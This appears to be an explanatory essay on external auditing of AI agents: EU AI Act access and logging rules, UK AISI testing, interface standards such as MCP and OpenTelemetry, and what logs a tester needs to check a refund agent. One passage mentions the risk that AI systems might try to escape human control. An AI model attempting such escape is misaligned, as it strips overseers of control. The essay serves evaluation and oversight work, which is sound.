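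Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the developer's invitation. It can request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The Act also requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically. Neither provision prescribes a protocol for tool calls or a file format for logs, so a company could meet a request through its private interface, and the experts would have to write their own connection to it.

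In a written answer of December 3, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Foreign Office says that UK AISI continues to test the most capable models before their release. It also says the institute will publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. The answer does not specify what these standards will cover.

NIST comes closest to discussing interfaces when it warns about a "fragmented ecosystem". That concern could lead to a standard common interface, which would also give testers a useful boundary but not the right to use it. The EU's rules provide a right of access but no common interface.

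Auditors also have a more basic need for specific claims to check and reliable ways to check them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not make structured, standardized safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. The refund agent is an easier case because the shop can claim that it never refunds more than the purchase price, and a tester can check this against the payment record. For the larger risks that concern Cotra, a common interface would carry the test's messages, but the auditor would still have to work out what test would be convincing.

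### Who writes the standards

Developers and platform companies write most of the interfaces testers would use, including MCP and OpenEnv. There is a practical case for this. A standard is useful to testers only if real products adopt it, and developers are more likely to adopt one that solves their own problems. They also know how their software fails. Once a specification is public, anyone can write a compatible server, so the outside tester with the fake payment service benefits from MCP even though its designers had other uses in mind.

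Standards often omit the features that testers need most, such as a reset command in MCP, or make them optional, such as the recording of tool arguments in OpenTelemetry. A developer gains customers when more tools work with its agent, but gains much less from a complete log that an outsider can demand.

Privacy is a good reason not to record customers' messages by default, and a reset command makes little sense for a live payment service, so the lack of testing features does not show that developers have kept them out on purpose. More likely, the people who would use such features have little say in what gets built. Testers could join the groups that maintain the standards, though a small evaluator may not have the staff to take part.

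Regulators and customers could also ask for particular records without choosing a protocol. For the refund agent, a short list would cover much of what a tester needs: the exact model version, the time of every action, the arguments the payment service received, and a visible mark wherever the shop had removed something. A developer could deliver these in ATIF or in its own format. Converting between formats is fairly easy, but it can't recover a time or an amount missing from the log.

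Testers can also write their own standards, as METR did with the Task Standard and UK AISI did with Inspect. Inspect gives outside testers a harness that no AI developer controls, but they still need the developer's permission to access a private agent.
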